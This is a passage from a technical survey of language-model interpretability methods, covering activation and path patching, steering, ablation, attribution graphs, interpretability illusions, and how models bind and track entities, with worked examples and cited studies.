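The activation at "Colosseum" reflects many things, including the language of the sentence and the landmark it names. Patching can detect only information that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that pairing the prompt with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where the model represents the language, while pairing it with one about the Louvre would show where it represents the landmark. Patching misses components that respond to both prompts in the same way, for instance because both should be completed with a place.

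The choice of prompts also matters in the field's standard test case, indirect object identification. GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this ability to a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-Inhibition heads use this information to steer attention away from "John", and Name Mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues re-examined this circuit in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026). With a corrupted prompt that contained three different names, one of the heads that detect repetition ranked second in importance. With a corrupted prompt that only swapped the names, the same head would not have ranked in the top 26, because the original and corrupted prompts then both repeat a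 name.

Patching can run in either direction. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the clean activations they replace are necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds only if both words are present. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising identifies both the head and the neuron, because breaking either breaks the answer. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves "Peace" missing. If a circuit instead has two heads that can each do the job alone, noising one of them has no effect, while denoising either one restores the answer.

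Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the difference between the noising and denoising results is an interaction effect, which measures how much a component's contribution depends on the rest of the model. If the contribution didn't depend on the rest of the model, both methods would give the same number. For one Name Mover head, restoring its clean output in the corrupted run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Corrupting its output in the clean run (noising) lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. The correlation between the two rankings of heads was 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differed in one word, but only 0.15 on indirect object identification in GPT-2 medium.

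The metric can also mislead. Adding 2 to a logit may raise a token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting value, so probabilities exaggerate the effect of components that act near a threshold. Accuracy is worse, since it ignores every contribution that doesn't change the top answer. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but it has a weakness too. In the Colosseum example, a patch that only destroyed the model's information about the landmark might leave "Rome" and "Paris" equally likely. The logit difference would rise from −2 to 0, for a score of 0.33, although the patch restored nothing. Looking at the two logits separately would reveal this. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) had already found that the choice of metric and how the prompt is corrupted could change the conclusions drawn about the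 same model.

Researchers also have to decide how many components to patch at once. In *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), patching single heads in a model that was writing rhymes had no measurable effect, and neither did patching the three most promising heads together, but patching five redirected 46% of the rhymes. Changing more heads can also have a smaller effect. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the 26 heads of the GPT-2 circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but it fell by only 3.68 when they corrupted all 144 heads. The other 118 heads help the model while the circuit works and push it toward the wrong name when it doesn't, so adding up scores for individual heads would not have predicted the result.

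### Path patching

A patch normally affects every later component that reads from the altered one. Suppose that patching head A changes the output and that head B reads from A. Ordinary patching gives the same result whether A acts entirely through B or acts on the output directly while B only strengthens or weakens the signal.

Path patching isolates the effect of a change along one route through the model. Ma and Rui do this in two runs. They first run the clean prompt with the residual stream at an early position replaced by its corrupted version, and save a chosen head's output at a later position. They then run the clean prompt again, leaving the early position unchanged and inserting only the saved output. Any resulting change in the answer must come from the early position's effect through that head.

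Repeating such experiments can uncover a whole circuit. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used path patching to find four groups of heads that pass information about the contents of a box from one group to the next. Such a route shows which components pass information to each other, but to identify that information, a researcher has to vary the prompts so that only one candidate piece of information differs, or patch only part of an activation.

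### Adding, removing and swapping directions

Steering changes an activation $h$ by adding a multiple of a chosen direction $v$, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. The direction might be the average activation on French texts minus the average on English texts, or a J-lens vector. In an experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers told a Claude model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while it processed the user's message. The model said "lightning" when it named the thought, but not earlier in its reply. The timing matters because a large enough $\alpha$ along a word's direction can make the model produce that word almost anywhere, which would be little evidence of how it normally uses the concept.

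Ablation instead removes everything a component carries. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many texts. Mean ablation is slightly better justified because zero has no special meaning for most activations. If ablating a head ruins the answer about the Colosseum, the head might have carried the landmark, the language or the fact that the sentence is about a place. This ambiguity is the main reason Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching with a well-chosen corrupted prompt in most cases.

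A more selective form of ablation erases a single direction, such as the one a probe has learned. If $w$ is that direction, scaled to length one, the erased activation is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

The dot product of $h'$ and $w$ is zero, so the probe now gives the same output for every activation, but the erasure may have side effects. The earlier toy state (1.2, 1.6, 3) held "plural" along (0.6, 0.8, 0) at strength 2. Erasing the "past tense" direction (1, 0, 0) leaves (0, 1.6, 3), which reduces the strength of "plural" to 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28. If the model then makes mistakes, they could be due to the weakened "plural". The model may also hold the erased property along other directions, so researchers train a new probe on the edited activations to check whether the property is still detectable.

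The coordinate swap used with the J-lens exchanges two concepts and leaves the rest alone. Let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for the concepts. The coordinates $c$ are the amounts of the two vectors that best account for the activation, which a matrix called the pseudoinverse, $V^{\dagger}$, computes. If $\sigma(c)$ is $c$ with its two entries exchanged, then

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{\dagger} h$$

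Suppose "soccer" has the vector (1, 0, 0), "rugby" has (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (3.6, 0.8, 2). In the plane of the two vectors, it consists of 3 units of soccer and 1 unit of rugby:

$$3 \times (1, 0, 0) + 1 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.6, 0.8, 0)$$

So $c$ = (3, 1), $\sigma(c)$ = (1, 3), and their difference is (−2, 2). The swap therefore removes two units of soccer and adds two of rugby:

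$$(3.6, 0.8, 2) - 2 \times (1, 0, 0) + 2 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.8, 2.4, 2)$$

The third number, which belongs to neither concept, stays at 2. Because the two vectors overlap, the dot products with them would have been 3.6 and 2.8, and exchanging those would have moved the wrong amounts. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, swapping soccer for rugby changed its answer from "Soccer" to "Rugby".

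Such a swap shows that these directions can determine the answer, but other parts of the activation might have the same effect. The researchers therefore took a full activation vector for each concept, split it into its J-space component and the remainder, and scaled both to the same size. Swapping the J-space components put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders. Even that 5% may have occurred because later layers used the remainder to write the concept back into the J-space. To test this, the researchers repeated the remainder swap while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their normal values in every layer, and the effect fell to zero.

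### Attribution graphs

The interventions described so far test causes that a researcher already suspects. An attribution graph maps the main influences on one output, including some that nobody thought to look for. Building the graph starts with a replacement model, in which learned features replace the original feed-forward parts. These features come from transcoders, which are networks similar to sparse autoencoders, except that they predict a feed-forward part's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation.

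For a given prompt, the method fixes the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. It also adds back whatever the features did not reproduce, as separate error terms, so the replacement gives exactly the original output. Each feature's input is then the sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and token embeddings. If a "Colosseum" feature has strength 2 and each unit of it adds 0.5 to the input of a "Rome" feature, the graph shows an arrow of weight 1 between them. Removing the weak arrows leaves a graph that a person can follow from the prompt to the answer.

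The graph describes the replacement model, though, and the original might reach the same answer another way. Researchers therefore suppress or strengthen a feature in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as expected from the arrows.

Even a graph that passes this test is incomplete. It doesn't explain the error terms, which can carry an important part of the computation. Because the method holds the attention weights fixed, a graph can show what a head copied from "Colosseum" but not why the head attended to that word. A graph for one prompt also may not apply to another. Interventions on the original model can confirm the influences a graph shows, but they can't reveal what it leaves out. The method also takes a lot of compute, and Ma and Rui describe training the transcoders as effectively a second training run. Tracing influences between the model's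 own neurons, as Arora and colleagues did, avoids that training and the resulting reconstruction errors.

### States the model would never produce

An intervention shows how a model behaves in an altered state, and researchers usually take this as evidence of how it behaves normally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined whether that inference is justified. Suppose all natural activations lie in a disc of radius 1. An intervention that combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which lies outside the disc even though both original points lie within it. Three common kinds of intervention on real models also shifted activations away from their usual distribution. Some tests of attribution graphs deliberately push activations further, multiplying a feature's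 strength by up to 15.

A shift is harmless if later layers ignore it. It is a problem if it activates a pathway that the model never normally uses and that happens to produce the expected answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network in which this happens. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes its output as

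$$y = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x$$

Only the third value carries the signal. The first has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it but is zero for every input. If we run the network on 1 and patch in the state for the input 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first and second axes, the state becomes (3, 2, 1). The original states, (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), differ along this direction because their first values differ, and the patch splits that difference between the first and second values. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the signal, even though the third value is still 1.

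The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 small using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. They applied it to a feed-forward layer with no known role in the circuit for indirect object identification. Patching the trained direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the right and wrong names, but patching the layer's entire activation increased the difference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction trained on the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect in the same test, which suggests that the model uses it.

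Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same test to the third axis of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. When they drop the part of it that doesn't affect the output, patching from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8, so the correct direction would fail the test too. This figure depends on leaving the direction shortened. If it is rescaled to length one, as the definition of patching requires, patching gives 5 again. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, so in this network the test can't distinguish the two directions with or without rescaling.

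Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching the trained direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about 85% in their own work with DAS on another task. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the logit difference is a fairer measure, because several components usually contribute to the same task, and three with this much influence would be enough to change the answer. Part of the disagreement is about what a successful patch should show. Activating a dormant pathway shows what the network can do, but it doesn't explain what the network did on an ordinary prompt.

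Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often successful interventions depend on pathways the model does not normally use. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and could become active only when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. Switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distributed alignment search (DAS) readily found the planted pathways. When those pathways involved unusual activity in individual neurons, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes relied on them.

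On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far a patched activation lies from natural ones did worse than guessing at detecting false successes, because patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen got better results by limiting later neurons to the range they show in normal runs with the same answer, then checking whether the patch still succeeded. This identified most of the false successes that involved unusual neuron activity, but it often failed when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

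In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended on unusual neuron activity, and none of the successes from patching a whole activation did. This is reassuring for ordinary patching, but the check can't rule out cases in which only the combination of neuron activity is unusual, because it detected no more than 2.6% of such cases when they were planted. The results give more reason to distrust trained directions, especially if researchers exclude the parts of the activation that the model most likely uses. In one such test on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on a grammar task looked suspicious.

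### Components that compensate and interact

Ablation can also understate a component's importance. When researchers remove a Name Mover head from GPT-2 small, backup heads take over part of its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such compensation offset about 70% of the loss, but they argue that the remaining 30% is usually still visible.

Removing several components together can reveal backup components. In experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, one backup head contributed 0.05 to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.31 after they corrupted the Name Movers' outputs. But three other heads that earlier work had labeled backups contributed about the same amount in both conditions, so the standard description of this well-studied circuit is not quite right.

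More generally, an effect measured in an intact model may not hold once something else has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, test this for a pair of heads with four measurements:

$$T = Y_{AB} - Y_{A} - Y_{B} + Y_{0}$$

$Y_0$ is the logit difference with both heads at their clean outputs, and $Y_{AB}$ is the value with both outputs replaced. $Y_A$ is the value with only A's output replaced and B held at its clean output, and $Y_B$ is the reverse. Suppose the clean logit difference is 4, replacing B alone lowers it to 3, and replacing A alone lowers it to 2. If replacing both lowers it to 1, replacing B has the same effect whether or not A is replaced, and $T$ is 0. If replacing both lowers it only to 2, replacing B has no effect once A is replaced, and $T$ is 1. Ordinary patching doesn't supply all four values, because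 B recomputes its output when a researcher patches A alone.

For pairs of S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small, $T$ was typically 2.62% of the Name Mover's usual effect, although the largest value in a typical run reached 17.4%. The Name Mover's effect therefore generally carried over well. However, the experiment fixed the Name Mover's output, which excluded the main way S-Inhibition heads influence it. The experiment also couldn't establish whether these pairs interact more than unrelated heads do, because most effects in the comparison group were too close to numerical noise.

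Kadu and colleagues also tried to predict $T$ from the results of patching one head at a time. A flexible model fitted to those results was off by 7.45 logits, while assuming no interaction gave an error of 0.010 logits. The single-head patches could not have shown that this assumption would work here.

### What a convincing causal claim needs

A claim such as "this head matters" is too vague to test. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a claim should specify the quantity it is about, the interventions it covers and the rival explanations that the evidence leaves open. For the Colosseum prompt, a specific claim would be that the residual stream at the landmark's position in some middle layer contains the information that later layers use to name the city.

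Patching in the state from the Louvre prompt should then produce "Paris", not just make "Rome" less likely, which almost any damage could do. States from prompts about other landmarks should produce the corresponding cities, and the result should hold when the prompts are reworded. Changing an unrelated direction or position by the same amount should have little effect. Kadu and colleagues show why the amounts have to match. In 105 of their 185 runs, patching two sites together seemed to give weaker evidence about some interaction than patching one at a time. Once both methods covered the same range of strengths, this happened in only 9.

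If one direction within that state carries the city, patching the whole state should work at least as well as patching that direction alone. If it doesn't, as in the feed-forward layer of GPT-2, patching the direction may be activating a dormant pathway, or other parts of the state may normally cancel the direction's effect. A direction found by training needs further evidence that the model uses it on ordinary prompts, such as a link to components known to write and read it.

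Researchers who claim to have found the whole circuit need a broader test. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend corrupting everything outside the proposed circuit at once and checking that the model still gives the right answers on prompts that vary every property the circuit is supposed to handle. If the explanation also predicts the effect of changing two parts together, researchers have to change both and measure the result.

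## How models tie entities to their attributes

Suppose a prompt begins "The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1". Probes might find the apple, the peach and both boxes in the model's activations, but they would find the same four things if the apple were in Box 1. To answer a question about Box 1, the model also needs a link between each object and its box, which researchers call binding. These links hold only in this prompt, so the model can't have learned them in training and must represent them somewhere in its activations. Tang and colleagues point out that most research on binding uses texts like this one, in which nothing moves afterwards.

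### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model marks both members of a pair with a shared binding identifier. If the identifiers are vectors added to the residual stream, the states at "peach" and "Box 1" are

$$h_{\text{peach}} = f(\text{peach}) + b_2, \qquad h_{\text{Box 1}} = g(\text{Box 1}) + c_2$$

Here $f$ and $g$ supply the part that depends on the particular object or box. The vectors $b_2$ and $c_2$ make up the identifier of the second pair, whatever it contains. To answer a question about Box 1, the model retrieves the object whose identifier matches the box's.

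On this account, exchanging two identifiers should exchange the answers. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, using short texts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They averaged the model's states at the second-mentioned country over many texts and subtracted the average for the first-mentioned country. The countries cancel out, which leaves the difference between the two identifiers. They then added this difference to the state at "France" and subtracted it from the state at "Thailand".

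Before the swap, the model chose the right capital at least 99% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 0% of the time for the first person and 3% for the second. The scoring compared only two answers, so an intervention that just disrupted the model's processing would have left accuracy near 50%. Instead, the model answered as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the identifiers on the names had the same effect. Swapping both sets made them match again and brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

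The identifiers also carried over between tasks. On texts with three pairs, the model scored 88% with identifiers estimated from the capitals task itself, 71% with identifiers from a task about colored shapes, and 30% with none. The swaps worked better in larger models. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model relied on a different mechanism, so models often but not always use binding identifiers.

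### What the identifiers count

The averaging could work only if the first pairs in different texts share something, and the second pairs do too. The identifiers therefore act like numbers that follow the order of mention, but they are not positions in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the positional information so that the model processed the two names as if they had traded places, the answers hardly changed.

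The numbers could reflect the order of names or the order of facts, which are usually the same. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, distinguished the two with texts such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the internal state at the end of a question about Carol resembled the usual state for a second fact in at least 96% of cases.

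Zhou also used the order of mention to control answers. Subtracting the average state after a question about a first fact from the average state after a question about a second fact gives a vector that should switch the model from the first fact to the second, whatever the two facts are. In one list, Petra eats buckwheat and Freya, mentioned next, eats amaranth. Adding the vector to the final state of a question about Petra should produce "amaranth", even though neither name appeared in the texts used to compute the vector. With lists of four facts and vectors for every pair of places, Qwen2.5-7B gave the intended answer in 84% of cases, Gemma 3 4B in 54% and Llama 3.1 8B in 36%. Random vectors almost never produced it.

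Organization by order of mention emerges during pretraining. Zhou tested checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open research model, and found that the earliest one organized questions by the person they named. By 42 billion training tokens, the model organized them by order of mention, although it still answered only half of them correctly.

A model needs more than one number to identify an attribute when an entity has several. If a text says that a table was designed in one country and made in another, the model has to keep the two countries apart. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B represent one number for the entity and another for the relation. The two numbers vary along different directions, so the attributes form a grid indexed by entity and relation. Shifting an internal state along the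 relation direction lowered the logit of the original answer and raised the logit of the answer in the neighboring cell.

### The circuit that retrieves an object

Identifiers explain how a model could store pairs, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, used path patching to study this process in LLaMA-7B. Their prompts placed seven objects in boxes labeled with random letters, for example "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ended with "Box F contains the". They found four groups of attention heads involved in producing the answer.

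At the first "F", the Structure Reader heads attend to the surrounding words and collect information about that phrase. At the second "F", in the question, the Position Detector heads attend back to the first one and pick up the position of its object. The Position Transmitter heads then bring that position to the last token, "the". The Value Fetcher heads, also at the last token, use the position to attend to "apple" and copy the word from there to the output. The earlier groups supply only the word's location.

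To identify what information traveled along this route, the researchers patched head outputs from one prompt into another. The first prompt listed a document, a pot and a cross, and included a question about the first box. The second listed a book, a cup and a computer, and included a question about the third box. If a head carries the object itself, copying its output from the second prompt into the first should change the answer to "computer". If it carries a position, the answer should become "cross", the third object in the first prompt. About 70% of the Position Detector and Position Transmitter heads carried position, while all the Value Fetchers carried the object. The Structure Readers did not respond clearly to any of the tests, and the researchers inferred their role from where they attend.

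The circuit has 72 heads. With every other head ablated, the model still identified the right object 66% of the time, the same as the full model, whereas random sets of 72 heads scored zero. The same circuit also works in Goat-7B, a version of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic, where it scored 73%, compared with 82% for the whole model. Copying the Value Fetchers' outputs from Goat-7B into the original model raised its accuracy to Goat-7B's level, so the fine-tuning had mostly strengthened an existing mechanism. Tang and colleagues later found corresponding groups of heads in CodeLlama-13B and Gemma 2 2B.

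### Lookbacks and what characters believe

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general pattern called the lookback. The model copies one piece of reference information, such as "second object", to two places. One copy, the address, is stored alongside the payload, which is information that may be useful later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token where the model uses the payload. An attention head at that token turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. Because the two match, the head attends to the right token and retrieves its payload. This is useful when a story comes before the question, because the model can store information under an address without working out every possible answer in advance.

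Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) support this part of the account in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They found small subspaces of the queries and keys in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B that hold binding information. The features in these subspaces raise attention when the query and key match.

The 2025 study used lookbacks to explain how models answer questions about characters' beliefs. In its stories, two people each fill an opaque container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, but "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains, because he did not see Carla fill it.

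The main experiment patched the state at the last token of the prompt. In a second story, Carla and the cup came first and the drinks were new, so the answer to the same question was "tea". When the researchers copied the last token's state from this story into the original one after layer 56 of Llama 3 70B, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, which shows that the state already contained the word. When they copied it at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer for both stories. In those layers, the state therefore held a pointer to the first drink, which the model then looked up in the story it was given.

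Further patching located the earlier steps. In layers 20 to 34, the states at the character and container tokens held their order numbers. In layers 33 to 38, these numbers were also in the state at the drink token, which links the character, container and drink. To answer a question about Carla and the cup, the model therefore first retrieves the number of the matching drink and then, in a second lookback, the drink itself.

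The model could have answered "coffee" just by looking up who filled what, so these results alone are weak evidence about beliefs. Stories in which one character sees the other are more informative. Adding that Bob can observe Carla's actions changes the answer about what Bob believes is in the cup from "unknown" to "coffee". Patching the sentence about what Bob can see produced this change in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens produced it after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch worked alone, but both together did. This is expected if the model uses a lookback, because replacing only the address or only the pointer leaves them mismatched.

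The retrieved information seems to include Carla's order number, but the stories had just two characters, so the researchers couldn't establish exactly what the information was. They also tested only stories that the model answered correctly, so the mechanism explains only its correct answers. They ran the same tests on Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 405B.

### When position is not enough

Position explains retrieval well when a text contains two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of 20 and found two other mechanisms at work. They separated the three with pairs of prompts such as these:

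| Original prompt | Prompt that supplies the patch |
|---|---|
| Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. |
| What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The researchers copied the final state from the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. With the positional mechanism, the copied state specifies the second pair, so the model should answer "jam". With the lexical mechanism, it specifies Ann, who loves ale in the first prompt. With the reflexive mechanism, it points to the answer's token, "pie".

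The model needs the reflexive mechanism for questions such as "Who loves tea?" because attention only reaches earlier tokens. "Tim" comes before "tea", so the state at "Tim" can't contain "tea". The model first has to use "tea" to obtain a pointer to "Tim". To check that the patch contained a pointer rather than the answer itself, one experiment used an answer, "cod", that did not occur in the original prompt. Patching at the same layer as before did not make the model produce "cod", because the pointer had nothing to point to. Patching one layer later, after retrieval, did.

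In nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, position accounted for most answers about pairs at the beginning and end of the list, but only about 20% of answers about pairs in the middle. For middle pairs, the models relied mainly on the lexical mechanism if the answer came last in its clause and on the reflexive mechanism if it came first. When none of the three mechanisms predicted the answer, the models usually chose an item close to the position that the patch specified. For example, a patch specifying the tenth pair might produce the item from the ninth or eleventh.

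Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarized this in a formula for the score of each pair $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

The indices $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ identify the pairs that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms therefore each favor a single pair. The positional term is a bell curve centered on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ is greatest for pairs in the middle. On a scale where 1 means identical, the formula's predictions for Gemma 2 2B had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities. Predictions based only on exact position scored 0.44, worse than treating all pairs as equally likely.

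Zhou's results suggest why the curve widens. The vectors for later facts lie closer together, and facts whose vectors had close neighbors were harder to select. But in an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms indicate the same pair, so an imprecise position signal doesn't necessarily cause a mistake. Mistakes become more likely as the prompt gets longer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put up to 500 tokens of filler between pairs, the lexical mechanism weakened and position became almost useless in the first half of the list, except for the first pair. They suggest this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

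### Newer models rely less on position

Attention by itself compares only content, so those nine models all encode position with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Many newer models vary this by layer. Some use RoPE only in layers whose heads attend to nearby tokens and omit it from layers that attend to the whole text.

In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching test on 22 models. Position was the leading mechanism in all 13 standard models, while the lexical or reflexive mechanism led in all nine hybrids, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Position accounted for 65% of the answers explained by one of the three mechanisms in Qwen2.5 72B and 22% in Gemma 4 2B. Architecture is not the only influence, since the two groups' ranges nearly overlap and Zhou's vectors worked better in Gemma 3 4B,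 a hybrid, than in the standard Llama 3.1 8B.

To isolate the effect of rotary position embeddings (RoPE), Enouen and Galhotra compared three small models with the same training settings. Limiting some layers to nearby tokens did not reduce the use of position, but also removing RoPE from the other layers halved the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones. After both changes, a probe identified an item's place in the list 83% of the time, down from 95%, but still identified the object paired with that item 99% of the time.

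The change made the model better at one task and worse at another. In texts of 16,000 tokens, the hybrid retrieved several requested items at once with 86% accuracy, compared with 35% for the standard model. But when the models had to pick one of four items whose four-word labels had two words in common, the hybrid scored 57% and the standard model 85%.

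## What models track when entities change

If the sentence "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" is added to the list of boxes from the last section, the binding between the apple and Box 0 is out of date. A model could update its representation of the boxes at every sentence, so that the apple's new location is in the activations before any question arrives. It could also leave the old binding unchanged and work out the answer only when a question names a box. Both approaches can produce the same answers, so researchers have had to examine the internal states to tell them apart.

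### Board states in Othello models

The best-known evidence that models keep track of a changing situation comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each new disc flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on transcripts that listed only the squares played, without showing the board or stating the rules. After training on 20 million random legal games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that opened at C5, a quarter of the game tree, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

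A small nonlinear probe classified each square as black, white or empty with an error of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The researchers then adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed to a different disc on one square. The model's predictions mostly switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board, so the model was using its internal board state to predict moves.

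Linear probes did much worse, with errors above 20% at every layer, which suggested that the model stored the board in some more complicated form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, the labels the earlier probes had used. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single direction can stand for black. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Adding one of these directions to the residual stream also shifted the model's predictions to fit an altered board, reducing their average number of errors relative to that board from 2.72 to 0.10.

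Late in the game, the model probably predicts legal moves using both its representation of the board and simpler rules. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves could sometimes be read from an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common toward the end. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules are enough once few squares are empty. However, editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these late positions.

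*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the finding to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on Othello moves, they all reached up to 99% accuracy in a test that matched their internal features to the board without supervision.

A model that predicts well doesn't necessarily represent the world coherently. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) cites two studies by Keyon Vafa and others. In one, transformers trained on city navigation made nearly perfect predictions from spatially incoherent internal maps. In the other, models trained on the paths of planets failed to recover Newtonian mechanics.

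A model can represent the complete board without updating it move by move. The Othello model has eight layers, but a game can last 60 moves, and deriving each board from the previous one would take about one layer per move. So the model must work out much of the board in parallel from the list of moves.

### Combining changes across layers

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies how a transformer can track changes, using sequences of shuffles. Suppose three objects start in the order ABC, and the instructions are to swap the first two, then the last two, then the first two, then the last two. Carrying out the swaps one at a time gives BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB.

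A faster method combines the instructions before applying them. The first pair amounts to "move the first object to the end", and so does the second pair. Together they amount to "move the first two objects to the end", which turns ABC into CAB in one step. If $h_{t,\ell}$ is the combined effect stored at position $t$ in layer $\ell$, the rule is

$$h_{t,\ell} = h_{t-2^{\ell-1},\,\ell-1}\; h_{t,\,\ell-1}$$

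where writing two effects side by side means applying the left one and then the right one. Each layer doubles the number of shuffles covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 of them.

The researchers trained models to predict the arrangement of three or five objects after each shuffle in a sequence of 100. To see how the models did it, they changed the first shuffle, then restored a given layer's original activations from the start of the sequence up to some position. The number of positions they had to restore to recover the original answer grew exponentially with depth, as the doubling rule predicts. It would have grown by one position per layer if the model simulated one shuffle per layer. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation.

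Some models added a shortcut by working out early whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of all arrangements and doesn't depend on the order of the shuffles. They then used the doubling method for the rest. Models without the shortcut generally handled long sequences better. Li and colleagues caution that their results are consistent with these methods but don't prove that the models use exactly these methods. They also leave open whether language models do the same with situations described in ordinary text.

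Small transformers can also learn the shortcut without learning to track exactly. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained one for five million updates on sequences of rearrangements of four objects, which have 24 possible orders. It tracked the exact order for only about nine steps. On longer sequences, it identified the correct half of the 24 orders 99.67% of the time, but within that half it was right only 8.28% of the time, about the same as guessing among 12. In related runs, once sequences were too long for exact tracking, reordering the earlier steps hardly affected the output. Some recurrent networks, which update a stored state at each step, learned to track five objects exactly.

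### Seven boxes

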